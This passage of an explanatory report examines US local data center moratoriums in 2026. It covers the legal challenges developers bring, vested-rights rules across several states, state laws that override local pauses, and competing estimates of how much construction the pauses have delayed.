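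Many benefits of such agreements arrive only when a site is fully operating, and governments often revise economic development agreements after a company misses its targets. Essential protections such as noise limits therefore belong in the zoning code, where they apply to every developer. Jackson and Bernard also suggest writing common benefit requirements into law so a city doesn't have to renegotiate them for each project.

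Lexington's planning commission wanted developers to submit decommissioning plans, which explain how they will remove equipment and restore the site after a data center closes. A plan alone is of little use if the owner has gone bankrupt, but a decommissioning bond guarantees money for the work.

The city should have an independent engineer update the estimate of removal costs every few years so that the bond can be adjusted to match. If removal would cost $10 million today and costs rise by 3% a year, the same work will cost about $18 million in 20 years, and a $10 million bond would cover only a little over half of it.

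Fines may not deter companies that spend billions on a campus. Jackson and Bernard recommend penalties that increase with repeated violations and can end with the loss of a permit. They also suggest that governments limit variances, which are exceptions to zoning rules, so that developers cannot negotiate their way around the standards.

### How other pauses ended

Few pauses have led to permanent rules so far, partly because most began in 2026. Mason, Michigan, created its technology district in less than five weeks, which suggests that a separate category like the one Lexington wants can be created in less than a year.

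Groton's permanent ban has a higher size threshold than its pause did, so the town now allows some facilities that the pause blocked. The ban still excludes every hyperscale project, because a building at its 12,500-square-foot limit would draw only 2.5 to 5 MW at hyperscale power densities.

Monterey Park and Coachella, California, replaced their pauses with full bans. Developers in Monterey Park now have no way to get local approval for a data center, however small or quiet, unless the city changes the law.

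In Louisville, by contrast, a council committee shelved a proposed pause, and a week later the planning commission released a draft ordinance on where data centers could go.

Mercer County, southwest of Lexington, wrote most of its rules before adopting a moratorium. Its planning commission recommended a final draft on July 30, after public meetings, and the fiscal court, the county's governing body, adopted the moratorium on August 11. The court then held a first reading of the ordinance and scheduled the second for September 28, the outcome of which is unclear. A county that writes its rules first needs a pause only long enough to prevent a rush of applications before the final vote.

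## Lawsuits and state laws that limit local pauses

By September 2026, developers across the country had filed federal lawsuits claiming that data center moratoriums singled them out, according to Law360's *Developers Allege Data Center Bans Defy Due Process*. In early rulings, a North Carolina judge exempted one developer from a county's pause, while a federal judge in Tennessee refused to block Nashville's. State law also limits some local governments. Pennsylvania's highest court ruled in 2001 that townships could not adopt development moratoriums, and a 2025 Florida law restricts new local land-use rules.

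### Grounds for a lawsuit

A developer can argue that the state never gave a city or county the power to pause construction. RCM Hill LLC made this argument on May 27 in its federal lawsuit over the short-lived moratorium in Hill County, Texas. The company had contracts to buy more than 800 acres and sought $100 million in damages. The following week, commissioners unanimously replaced the pause with a checklist for developers. Goldenstein reported for The Texas Tribune that Texas counties typically cannot block development. County Judge Shane Brassell believed the checklist was more legally defensible than the pause.

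A developer can also challenge a pause over defects in the notice or findings. The council can often fix them by voting again, but until it does, the pause may not protect it.

A developer with a vested right can make the narrower argument that the pause cannot stop its project, even if the pause is valid for everyone else.

Developers also commonly claim unequal treatment. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), the US Supreme Court held that a single property owner can sue if officials intentionally treated it differently from similar owners without a rational basis. A pause that affects only one pending project is not necessarily unequal, since officials often discover a gap in the zoning code when someone applies. A developer has a better case if staff kept reviewing a similar application from another company.

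Finally, a developer can claim that the pause took its property. The Fifth Amendment requires governments to pay for property they take for public use, and courts sometimes apply this requirement to rules that leave the owner in possession of the land but severely limit its use.

### Why a temporary halt is not automatically a taking

The leading case is *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency*, which the Supreme Court decided 6–3 in 2002. Runoff from construction was feeding algae and clouding the water in Lake Tahoe, on the California-Nevada border. The regional planning agency halted nearly all building on the most sensitive land while it wrote a new plan. Its two consecutive moratoriums lasted 32 months in total, from August 1981 to April 1984.

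Landowners argued that the agency owed them compensation because they could not build anything during that time. They relied on *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), in which the Court held that a rule depriving land of all economic value is generally a taking. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority in the Tahoe case, rejected the comparison because land regains its value when a temporary halt ends. He also warned that automatic compensation would push governments to rush their planning or abandon moratoriums.

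The ruling does not make every moratorium safe. Stevens wrote that one lasting more than a year might deserve to be "viewed with special skepticism." Courts decide such cases with a balancing test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), which has three main factors:

- the economic effect on the owner
- how far the rule interferes with the expectations behind the owner's investment
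- the character of the government's action

If a court finds that a temporary rule was a taking, the government owes compensation for the time the rule was in force, even if it has since repealed the rule.

### Testing a 12-month pause renewed once

Suppose a county pauses data centers for 12 months, then renews the pause for another 12. A developer owns a site that would be worth $40 million with permission to build. At a discount rate of 8% a year, the two-year delay reduces the present value of the site to about $34.3 million, a loss of 14%. In *Penn Central*, the Court noted that it had upheld a zoning law that cut a property's value by 75%, so a 14% loss is unlikely to establish a taking.

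The loss could be much larger if the delay ended the project, for example because the developer lost its place in the utility's queue. If the land were then worth only $10 million as a warehouse site, the loss would be 75%. The developer would still have to show that the pause caused the loss.

The developer's expectations depend on what it knew when it invested. A company that bought land already zoned for data centers, before anyone discussed a pause, has a better claim than one that bought during the debate. But even the first company could not reasonably expect the zoning to stay the same forever.

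The character of the pause favors the county if it applies to all similar projects and gives staff time to write rules. The county's case is also stronger because the owner can still use the land for other purposes, which most of the Tahoe landowners could not. The county would probably win, but the second year of the pause would be harder to defend if staff had done little work in the first.

An indefinite halt carries more risk. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let a developer's takings and due process claims go ahead after Nashville refused to process a building permit application normally for an ordinary development site, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary*. The city had said it might someday build a road in the area, according to the Pacific Legal Foundation, which supports the developer. The court decided only that the developer could sue now, not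 whether the city had taken the property. The Sixth Circuit covers Tennessee, Kentucky, Ohio and Michigan, all of which have places with data center pauses or bans.

### When a right to build vests

States differ on how far a project must get before new rules can no longer stop it. The table gives the general rule in six states, and each rule has exceptions. The last column shows what would probably happen to a developer that had filed a complete application but had no permit or other approval when a new restriction took effect.

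| State | What usually protects a project | Application filed, nothing approved |
|---|---|---|
| California | A building permit, plus substantial work or spending that relied on it | Not protected |
| Michigan | A building permit, plus substantial construction | Not protected |
| Virginia | A significant official approval of the specific project, plus substantial spending | Not protected |
| Texas | Filing the first permit application for the project | Protected from many later rules |
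| Washington | Filing a complete building permit application | Protected |
| Pennsylvania | Filing a subdivision or land development plan | Protected |

In states that protect projects from the time developers apply, announcing a pause in advance can defeat its purpose, because developers can apply before it starts. Fort Worth faces this risk. In California or Michigan, a council can wait longer without losing control of a project, though a developer that already has a permit may start building quickly to secure its rights.

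In an example of early protection, Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, adopted new data center zoning in October 2026, but its planning commission approved a data center 5–0 under the previous rules on November 12 because the developers had already filed their plan. One of them, Boyle Construction, said it would try to meet as many of the new requirements as possible, according to *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* (Giella, 2026).

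A dispute in Trenton, Ohio, involves a project much further along. In November about 80% of voters approved a charter amendment prohibiting data centers above 25 MW. The real estate company Prologis was already building a 250 MW data center there. Prologis sued in federal court on November 12, arguing that the amendment could not apply to a project on which it had spent more than $42 million. Trenton had issued a zoning certificate in December 2025, and Giella reported that the city kept issuing permits while a resident's appeal was pending.

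Prologis has a strong claim because it had official approvals and construction was under way. Residents could argue that Prologis spent money at its own risk after the appeal began, but the city rejected the appeal in June. Residents' attorneys have demanded that Trenton revoke the zoning certificate. In mid-November, that demand was still under review, and the city said it would defend the lawsuit.

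### Chatham County and Nashville

Two of the most developed lawsuits over pauses depend partly on whether a zoning official's statement can protect a project that has no building permit.

In Chatham County, North Carolina, ECO TIP West owns an industrial site where it plans a 750 MW data center that would include cryptocurrency mining. In October 2025, Duke Energy required confirmation that the zoning allowed this use for the project to keep its place in the queue for power. The county's planning department confirmed that data processing was permitted by right if the site had public water and sewer service. It sent a more definite letter the next day, after the water provider confirmed that service was available.

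Commissioners in Chatham County, North Carolina, adopted a 12-month moratorium on February 11, 2026. In their findings, they cited water and electricity use, pollution, electronic waste and noise, according to the dataset *North Carolina Moratoria*. According to the county, the commissioners' chair, Amanda Robertson, said it needed time to "properly investigate and plan ahead."

ECO TIP West LLC's *Complaint* (2026), filed in April, argues that the planning department's letters were a development permit and that the company had spent more than $11 million in reliance on official approvals. North Carolina exempts projects from a moratorium if their developers have spent substantial sums in good-faith reliance on a valid approval, unless there is an imminent threat to health or safety. The complaint also claims that commissioners rushed the pause, violated state procedures and excluded the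 company from private discussions with data center opponents.

The county can reasonably argue that officials may confirm that zoning allows a use without approving the design of a particular building. But in September a state judge ruled for the company. Law360's headline, *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban*, describes an exemption, while the article's summary reports more broadly that the judge "rejected" the moratorium. If the ruling exempts only ECO TIP, other developers must still wait until February 2027.

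At the end of September, commissioners in Forsyth County, North Carolina, rejected a proposed pause after their attorney warned of possible lawsuits (Laissle, 2026, *Forsyth rejects data center moratorium proposal over legal concerns*).

In Nashville, DC BLOX, an Atlanta company, applied in 2026 for permits for a data center beside the city's zoo, and the zoning administrator found that the existing zoning allowed it. On July 21, the council unanimously paused data center permits until December 1 and adopted strict permanent rules at the same meeting. DC BLOX sued in federal court on August 11, calling the pause a "targeted attack," the Nashville Scene reported.

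DC Blox claims that the city rushed to adopt the pause after the company's plans became public, according to Axios' *DC Blox sues over Metro's data center moratorium* (2026). It also alleges that the city treated another pending data center application differently, according to Techstrong IT. That allegation could support an equal protection claim if the two projects were similar and had reached the same stage.

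In October, the judge denied a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked the pause while the case continued. Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit* reports that the judge dismissed the suit partly because the company had described its property interest inconsistently. The dismissal was without prejudice, so the company can refile. Byrom (2026), in *DC Blox Lawsuit Thrown Out By Judge, Preliminary Injunction Denied*, reports that the judge dismissed three of nine claims and gave the company 21 days to clarify them. The accounts conflict on how much of the case survived, but neither reports that the judge ruled the pause lawful.

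Developers often struggle to end a pause early. In 2024, the federal district court in Minnesota refused to block a moratorium in Lino Lakes, a Minneapolis suburb, because the plaintiffs had not shown that they would suffer irreparable harm. That case did not involve data centers, but developers seeking a preliminary injunction in federal court must meet the same requirement.

Nashville's pause expired on December 1 with the federal case unresolved. Another hearing was due that week, according to The Nashville Focal's *Nashville Data Center Moratorium Lifts as Court and Zoning Hearings Converge* (2026). By then, the larger issue was whether DC BLOX had to follow the permanent rules. The city's Board of Zoning Appeals ruled on December 3 that the company did, Montesinos (2026) reported in *Nashville Zoo gets zoning victory in fight against proposed data center*.

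The zoo's representative, Bill Herbert, told the board that under Tennessee law a developer needs an issued building permit to have a vested right, and that DC BLOX had none. The company's attorney, Doug Sloan, replied that it was "vested in a use." The zoning administrator, Joey Hargis, supported the new rules but believed state law prevented the city from applying them to the project. The board's chair, Ross Pepper, called the law "weirdly written" and sided with the zoo. DC BLOX can appeal to a local court but had not decided whether to, according to The Nashville Focal's *Nashville Zoning Board Deals Setback to DC BLOX Data Center Near Zoo* (2026).

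### Other cases over pauses and denials

In August 2026, Raeden Acquisitions and Cal Realty sued Gibraltar, Michigan, in federal court, claiming that the city's moratorium unlawfully stopped their application (Petrus, 2026, *Data center developer sues Gibraltar, claiming moratorium unlawfully halted project*). They had proposed a 100 MW data center on a former steel mill site (Allnutt, 2026, *Gibraltar faces data center developer lawsuit after city passes moratorium*). Under Michigan's general rule, an application alone would not give them a vested right, so they may need to show that the city adopted the moratorium improperly or treated them unfairly.

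The same month, a company sued DeKalb County, Georgia, for $30 million. It claims county leaders misled it for several years by promising it could build a data center on its land, then adopted a moratorium, according to WSB-TV's *$30M lawsuit claims DeKalb leaders approved building data center, then issued moratorium* (2026). Written approval would be much stronger evidence than a verbal promise. No news outlet appears to have reported a final ruling in the Gibraltar or DeKalb case by early December.

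Developers in Hood County, Texas, argued that their concept plan for two data centers had been approved automatically. A state district judge dismissed their lawsuit in July, so the county could still review the projects, according to KTTZ's *Hood County judge dismisses lawsuit seeking automatic approval of proposed data centers* (2026). The ruling does not establish that a Texas county can adopt a moratorium.

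Rejecting a single project can also lead to a lawsuit. In September 2025, Saline Township, Michigan, refused to rezone farmland for a data center. Developer Related Digital and landowners sued, arguing that the township was illegally excluding a legitimate land use. The township settled within weeks and allowed the project with conditions. A settlement sets no legal precedent, but this one shows how the cost of defending a case can change a small government's decision.

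### Pennsylvania: planning without a moratorium

In *Naylor v. Township of Hellam* (2001), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court struck down a one-year moratorium that a township had imposed on certain new development to give itself time to revise its plan and zoning. The court held that the state's planning code let the township write and amend zoning rules but not suspend development while it did so.

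Pennsylvania municipalities can gain time through the state's pending ordinance doctrine, which lets officials refuse a building permit for a use that a publicly proposed zoning change would forbid. The doctrine does not stop a land development plan that has already been filed, so a township has to propose its new rules before the developer files.

A complete ban is also risky in Pennsylvania, because each municipality's zoning must generally allow every lawful use somewhere. If a township decides that its code unlawfully excludes data centers, it can declare the code invalid and take 180 days to correct it. During that period, it does not have to consider developers' challenges based on the same defect. This procedure is the closest thing to a pause, but its purpose is to change the zoning so that data centers are allowed somewhere in the township.

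### Florida: SB 180 and the 2026 pauses

Florida's SB 180 began as a hurricane recovery bill, and Gov. Ron DeSantis signed it in June 2025. As enacted, it bars local governments from adopting "more restrictive or burdensome" land-use rules or review procedures before October 1, 2027, if their county was covered by a federal disaster declaration for Hurricane Debby, Helene or Milton. Together, those declarations covered the whole state. Residents and business owners can sue to block rules that violate the law.

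SB 180's specific ban on moratoriums after those three storms refers to damaged property, so a city could argue that it may pause a data center on undamaged land. A developer could answer that refusing to process applications is a more burdensome procedure, which the law forbids whether or not a storm damaged the site.

Local governments have challenged SB 180 in court, and its Senate sponsor, Nick DiCeglie, filed a bill for the 2026 session to narrow it, so a council relying on the law's original wording should check for later amendments and rulings. Florida's separate 2026 data center law gives local governments a better argument for controlling where large facilities go, because courts usually apply the newer and more specific law when two laws conflict.

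That principle helps Lakeland and Leon County, whose pauses cover only large facilities or large power users. Alachua's proposed pause on every data center is more open to legal challenge, because the 2026 law would not help it justify stopping a small one. A Florida city could reduce its risk by copying the 2026 law's definition of a large facility and leaving smaller projects under existing rules. It would still be safer citing that law than relying on general zoning powers, at least until a court decides how the two laws interact.

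### State and federal overrides

West Virginia has gone further than Florida by overriding local rules specifically for data centers. House Bill 2014, which Gov. Patrick Morrisey signed in April 2025, prevents cities and counties from applying zoning, noise and other restrictions to data centers the state certifies as "high impact," so a local pause cannot stop those projects.

Montana's Right to Compute Act, also from 2025, limits government restrictions on the private ownership and use of computing equipment. Restrictions must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest in public health or safety. A developer could use the law to challenge a pause, although local officials could argue that they are regulating buildings, noise and water rather than computing.

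A North Carolina law from December 2024 generally requires a local government to get written consent from all affected owners before it reduces the uses its zoning allows on their land. ECO TIP argues in its complaint that Chatham's temporary halt violated this rule. A permanent ordinance that removes data centers from a list of permitted uses would be even more clearly open to challenge, so after a pause, counties in the state may have to rely more on standards for noise, water and distance from homes.

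Most state legislatures were out of session in early December 2026, so many new attempts to override local pauses would have to wait until 2027. In contrast, Tennessee lawmakers were considering House Bills 24 and 27, which The Nashville Focal described as proposals to limit data centers.

Congress does not appear to have passed any law overriding local data center pauses. In a December 2025 executive order, President Donald Trump called for federal legislation to override many state AI laws, but not those on data center infrastructure, except through general permitting reforms. His July 2025 order seeks faster federal permits for data centers and makes federal land available for them. Local zoning generally does not bind the federal government on its own land, so a developer that leases that land may be able to avoid a county's pause.

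### Drafting a pause that can survive a challenge

The ordinance should cite the state law that authorizes it and follow each required step for notice, hearings and findings. The findings should connect local evidence to a gap in the existing rules. For example, a county that has not estimated its spare water capacity can explain why it needs an estimate before approving another large user.

The same restriction should apply to every project of the same type and stage. If Nashville had a good reason to keep reviewing one application while stopping another, a record of that reason from before DC BLOX sued would help the city. Officials should also avoid remarks that suggest they have already made up their minds or want to punish a company. A developer challenging Milwaukee's pause could quote Alderman Alex Brower's remark about "tech barons."

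An exemption for vested rights lets a city resolve a valid claim without losing the whole pause. Charlotte, for example, allows projects exempt under state law to continue. A moratorium ordinance should set a deadline for developers to submit their permits and spending records, require a written decision, and allow appeals. Without that process, a dispute over one project may go straight to court.

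Staff can take similar care with zoning letters by stating that a letter describes only the current rules, does not approve a project and does not protect it from later changes. This wording might not have defeated ECO TIP's claim, but it would have made it harder for the company to justify relying on the letter.

A fixed end date and a work schedule help show that the pause is temporary. Before extending the pause, the council should publish what staff have finished, what remains, and why that needs more time. A 12-month extension is hard to justify if the only unfinished task is a hearing that the council could hold next month.

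## How much construction the pauses have delayed

In October 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that local moratoriums were likely to delay about 2.3 gigawatts (GW) of planned data center capacity in the United States. That is roughly 11% of the 21 GW or so that developers had planned in places with a moratorium. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, reported that opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The two figures cover different causes, periods and kinds of project.

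### The SemiAnalysis audit

SemiAnalysis checked projects one by one and found only three that the pauses were likely to delay, Tom's Hardware reported. The three total 2.3 GW, about 6% of the 38 GW the firm expects to come online in 2027, although they may not all have been due that year. The estimate excludes a Texas state pause on environmental permits.

The three projects average nearly 770 megawatts (MW), so the result depends on a few very large campuses. If SemiAnalysis overlooked a single delay of that size, the share would rise from 11% to about 15%.

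The total had grown since September, when the firm estimated that 1.5 GW of the roughly 20 GW planned in the affected areas faced delay, according to *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026). Between the two estimates, planned capacity in those areas rose by only about 5%, while delayed capacity rose by half. A single additional project could account for the increase in delayed capacity.

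SemiAnalysis says its *Datacenter Industry Model* tracks more than 5,000 facilities using permits, property records, power use and satellite images. These records are better evidence of progress than a developer's press release. But SemiAnalysis sells this data, and its customers include large technology companies, energy firms and Wall Street investors. These customers need accurate forecasts, though many also benefit when investors have confidence in the industry. Only paying customers can see the detailed data, so it is expensive to check.

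The October estimate was also made before Loudoun County's pause and the size limit that voters in Trenton, Ohio, approved in November. Either decision could add to the total, depending on which projects are exempt.

### Why most pauses miss a project

Many pauses cover places where nobody was about to build. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) examined Fulton, Marshall, Putnam and White counties in Indiana, which all had moratoriums. None had a data center, and the researchers' firm knew of only early-stage proposals there.

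SemiAnalysis counted less than 5 MW of planned data center capacity in Maine when Gov. Janet Mills vetoed the state's moratorium. That figure is hard to reconcile with the $550 million project in Jay that Mills wanted to protect, since a data center at that price would normally be much larger. The count is probably so low because SemiAnalysis leaves projects it considers improbable out of its construction forecasts. Excluding them makes sense for predicting national capacity, but it can hide a loss that matters a great deal to one town.

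Other pauses begin after a project has its permits or a vested right. For example, Denver's pause began too late to affect the first CoreSite building, and Indianapolis's began too late to affect three approved projects.

A pause can also end before a developer needs the blocked approval. Knuhtsen and colleagues note that a data center can take more than four years from land purchase to delivery. Suppose a developer buys land in January 2026 and plans to seek a building permit in September 2027. A one-year pause on building permits starting in June 2026 would not delay the project, because the developer could spend that year arranging financing, ordering equipment and waiting for the utility's study.

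The same pause could delay a project if it also stopped a rezoning that the lender required before financing. An extension could also delay a project. For example, a developer who had planned to wait out Charlotte's original pause may now lose most of a year.

### Data Center Watch's larger figure

January through March 2026 was the worst quarter on record for blocked and delayed data center projects, according to *Q1 2026* by Data Center Watch, which is run by the AI research firm 10a Labs (The Next Web, *Grassroots opposition blocked $130 billion in US data center projects*). The quarter's total was $130 billion, close to the $156 billion for all of 2025 (The Online Citizen, *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter*, 2026). The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 over the same quarter (Fortune, 2026).

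| | SemiAnalysis | Data Center Watch |
|---|---|---|
| Date or period | October 2026 | January–March 2026 |
| Cause | Local moratoriums | All local opposition |
| Effect counted | Likely delays | Projects blocked or delayed |
| Projects covered | Those the firm considers realistic | Probably all announced projects |
| Result | 3 projects, about 2.3 GW | At least 75 projects, about $130 billion |

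Data Center Watch's total includes projects that opponents stopped without a moratorium, for example by persuading a council to refuse a rezoning. Its data also end before the summer of 2026, when most of the current pauses began. The total therefore does not measure how much construction those pauses delayed, but it does show that opponents were already stopping projects before moratoriums became common.

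Dollars are hard to convert into megawatts because a project's announced value may or may not include its servers, which can cost more than the building. The $130 billion total also combines cancellations with delays of any length. If opponents held up a $2 billion campus for two months, its full value could count toward the total, although the developer might lose only a small part of that.

The two methods can treat the same event differently. In Howell Township, Michigan, the developer of a Meta-backed campus withdrew its rezoning request after the township adopted a pause. Data Center Watch could count the withdrawal as a blocked project worth $1 billion. SemiAnalysis might count no lost capacity, because a project without zoning may also lack equipment, a power agreement and a realistic opening date. Knuhtsen and colleagues place most rejected rezonings and withdrawn proposals in this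 early stage.

Opposition can delay even a well-funded project. Oracle and the developer STACK planned a campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, that would generate its own electricity from gas. State officials postponed their decision on its air permits and ordered a public hearing after receiving about 7,155 comments. Oracle then replaced the planned turbines with fuel cells, but the site still needed a new gas pipeline. The State Land Office refused to let the pipeline cross state land, and federal regulators opened a full review of the route. SemiAnalysis now expects the first power in 2029 instead of 2027. Local opposition slowed the project at several points, but the lack of a pipeline was the main obstacle, and no local moratorium was involved.

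A third, still larger estimate comes from Live in the Future's July blog post *America's Compute NIMBYs Have Frozen 38 GW of Data Center Capacity*, which cites Bernstein Research as finding that opposition and regulation had "stranded" 38 GW. That is more than 16 times SemiAnalysis's estimate for moratoriums, but it also covers zoning fights and other regulatory resistance, so it should not serve as an estimate of what moratoriums have delayed. The post is also a secondhand account, and its figure of 15 GW for the entire operating US fleet looks too low, since Watten, Bistline and Blanford counted 21.3 GW added between 2015 and 2024.

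### Delays with other causes

Developers miss deadlines for many reasons. In February, the research firm Sightline Climate estimated that up to half of the projects due in 2026 could slip because of the combined effect of power shortages, equipment shortages and local opposition. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) also reported the firm's finding that data center additions reached a record of nearly 6 GW in 2025 and were on course for another record in 2026. In April, Semafor's *US data center buildout slows on supply hurdles* (2026) emphasized a shortage of electrical equipment, much of which builders import from China.

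Knuhtsen and colleagues dispute the Sightline estimate. It was based on about 5 GW being under construction out of 12 GW due in 2026, but they found that the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than 5 GW for themselves. They also argue that many of the projects counted as delayed were never likely to open in 2026. For example, one developer was still looking for customers and partners when it announced a 400 MW Texas campus in June 2025, with a first phase due in early 2026.

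A delay should be attributed to a local pause only if the project would otherwise have been ready to proceed. A developer without transformers or a grid connection may blame a moratorium for time the developer would have lost anyway.

### The Texas permit pause

Texas has more operating data centers than any state except Virginia, according to *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026). Gov. Greg Abbott had promoted the industry but changed course in the summer of 2026, as rural residents objected to its demands for power and water and his reelection campaign approached.

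On August 3, Abbott ordered an audit of data centers seeking to connect to the grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) and paused approvals of their connections. *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026) reported that he extended the pause to environmental permits on September 21. He told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) to issue no permits to data center projects until ERCOT and the state's Water Development Board had finished their audits. TCEQ handles permits for air pollution and for stormwater from construction sites, so the order could also block gas turbines that developers wanted for on-site power.

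Some permitting continued during the pause. The groups FracTracker and Public Citizen identified 35 permitting actions in the weeks after the order (Baddour, 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds*). TCEQ said it was complying (Foxhall, 2026, *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*). It then suspended the permits, shut down its automated filing system and required paper applications that staff could review.

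Abbott lost the November 3 election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had predicted that he would lift the pause as soon as voting ended. Ten days later, his office told TCEQ that ERCOT had finished gathering information on how data centers might affect communities. *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (Mesa, 2026) reports that the agency had resumed issuing permits by November 16.

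ERCOT had received answers from 93% of 465 projects but was not due to report its full findings until December 10. *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (Foxhall, 2026) reported that state regulators planned to discuss the findings a week later. Abbott's original reason for the pause was that TCEQ needed to consider the audit's information when reviewing permits. By resuming permitting before the report was out, the agency gave up much of that benefit. Kathryn Guerra of Public Citizen criticized TCEQ for issuing permits without sharing ERCOT's results or explaining how it would use them.

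The environmental permit pause lasted about eight weeks, from September 21 to mid-November. That is a short interruption for most projects, but it could matter to one with a fixed delivery date. No news outlet appears to have reported an end to the separate pause on grid connections, so a developer with an air permit might still be unable to connect. No one appears to have published an estimate of how much construction the Texas orders delayed.

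### Construction in 2027 and 2028

Barkin and colleagues consider most construction due in 2027 secure. Developers had already started building about three-quarters of the 33.8 GW due that year in the 20 leading states. A new pause could more easily affect the remaining 8 GW or so.

SemiAnalysis's forecasts may be too high. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) predicts that developers will add more than 50 GW worldwide in 2027, while the investor Brad Gerstner expected only about 25 GW. But the report identifies more than 24 GW in advanced construction at just 40 campuses, which makes Gerstner's figure look low.

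The outlook for 2028 is less certain because developers have not started building most of the 62.2 GW of new US capacity that SemiAnalysis expects that year. Texas accounts for close to 30% of it, or about 18 GW. That is nearly eight times the capacity that local moratoriums were likely to delay in October, so a long statewide pause in Texas could have a larger effect than hundreds of local ones.

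Two days before the election, Barkin and colleagues called a prolonged Texas permit freeze the greatest risk to their forecast. A December restart would have been a short interruption that some projects could absorb. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) resumed permitting more than three weeks earlier than that, which removed the immediate problem.

A Hinojosa victory could bring it back. She promised an "immediate moratorium" until the legislature passes new protections. The regular session runs from January 12 to May 31, 2027. If she imposed a pause in mid-January and lifted it at the end of the session, it would last about four and a half months. Waiting for new laws to take effect in late summer would add several more months. Developers who obtain permits in the meantime may avoid the delay.

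On October 9, Oregon expanded its earlier freeze on the use of state land to also cover air and water-discharge permits through July 1, 2027. Developers had planned about 30 GW for 2028 across the states where at least one candidate for governor wanted a pause. Barkin and colleagues calculated that only 5.7 GW would be exposed to a pause if the less restrictive candidate won in each state. These figures measure the capacity a pause could affect, and the amount delayed could be smaller because many projects might already have their permits.

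### Projects never proposed and projects that move

Nobody has counted the data centers that developers chose not to propose because of a moratorium. These decisions leave no applications to check, and developers rarely announce sites they have ruled out. A researcher could compare land purchases and utility requests in counties with pauses to those in similar counties without them, but most pauses are too recent for a convincing result.

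Fewer proposals would not necessarily mean less construction, because many proposed data centers may never be built anyway. As of April 2026, ERCOT, the grid operator for most of Texas, was assessing requests from large customers for more than 410 GW, nearly five times the state's record demand. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider 311 GW of data center demand in Texas unlikely to materialize.

The evidence that developers move to other places is somewhat better. In Aurora, Vantage looked for another site while the city debated a pause, and developers in Virginia have searched farther south. Axios' *Data center investors are overlooking the political risks* reported in August that investors said plenty of states remained where companies could build or expand. The cooling company Iceotope argues that capital "relocates" when a community refuses a project, but it sells equipment to the industry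 and does not trace the money from one site to another.

A pause can keep a data center out of a town but leave national construction almost unchanged if the developer builds elsewhere in the country. Moving can still delay the project, because the developer may have to start over with a new utility study and new permits. Developers could also move projects abroad, but the evidence from SemiAnalysis, Data Center Watch and Axios doesn't identify any data center that left the United States because of a local pause.

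### Better terms for communities

Barkin and colleagues report that some developers have begun offering communities credits toward household electric bills, and that Amazon Web Services and Google have started moving away from nondisclosure agreements. Their example of a bill credit comes from Australia, where AirTrunk proposed a community package of A$37 million, or 1% of the cost of the A$3.7 billion data center it would accompany.

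These changes are a response to the wider backlash, so it is hard to tell how much moratoriums contributed. The best evidence would be a project whose developer accepted stricter terms after a pause than it had offered before. Even large concessions may not win approval. Iceotope found that communities had rejected plans with closed-loop cooling and noise limits.

Lasting rules could also affect more projects than the pauses do. In posts collected by PulseAugur, SemiAnalysis argued that a one-year pause can give governments time to write the rules they want, as laws that remain in force after the moratorium expires. Its analysts therefore care more about how many projects remain viable under the new rules and electric rates than about how many places have a pause. Some projects that survive a pause may become too expensive afterward, and an audit of delays during the pause would miss them.

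### Financing costs

Moratoriums could make borrowing more expensive if lenders charge higher interest rates to cover the risk that a project stalls. One extra percentage point on $1 billion of debt would add $10 million a year in interest.

There is little sign so far that the pauses have raised financing costs. Axios found in August that investors remained confident and expected much of the opposition to fade after the midterm elections. One Wall Street executive advised against favoring or avoiding any single state. Axios thought investors might be underestimating the political risk, so financing costs could still rise. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that, as of October, companies had signed nearly $1 trillion in binding data center leases in 2026. They expect interest rates to rise because the industry needs so much capital, not because of local pauses.

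### AI development

Fewer data centers could slow AI development by limiting the computing power available to train and run models. In *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting*, Korolov (2026) argued in August that companies should expect stalled AI projects as moratoriums and power shortages spread. This forecast covers the combined effect of several constraints, not the effect of local pauses alone.

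By contrast, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect a large increase in computing power, cheaper and more capable AI, and faster progress in 2027. Even if all 2.3 GW of delayed US capacity had been due that year, it would equal less than 5% of the 50 GW they expect worldwide. Neither forecast measures how moratoriums affect AI models, and no study appears to have found an effect.

How much a construction delay slows AI development also depends on whether companies are short of chips or buildings. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think memory and processor chips could become the main constraint in 2027 or 2028. If companies lack the chips to fill their existing buildings, delaying another one would have little effect. The delay would matter more if chips were plentiful and buildings were scarce, especially if a state pause stopped several large campuses at once.
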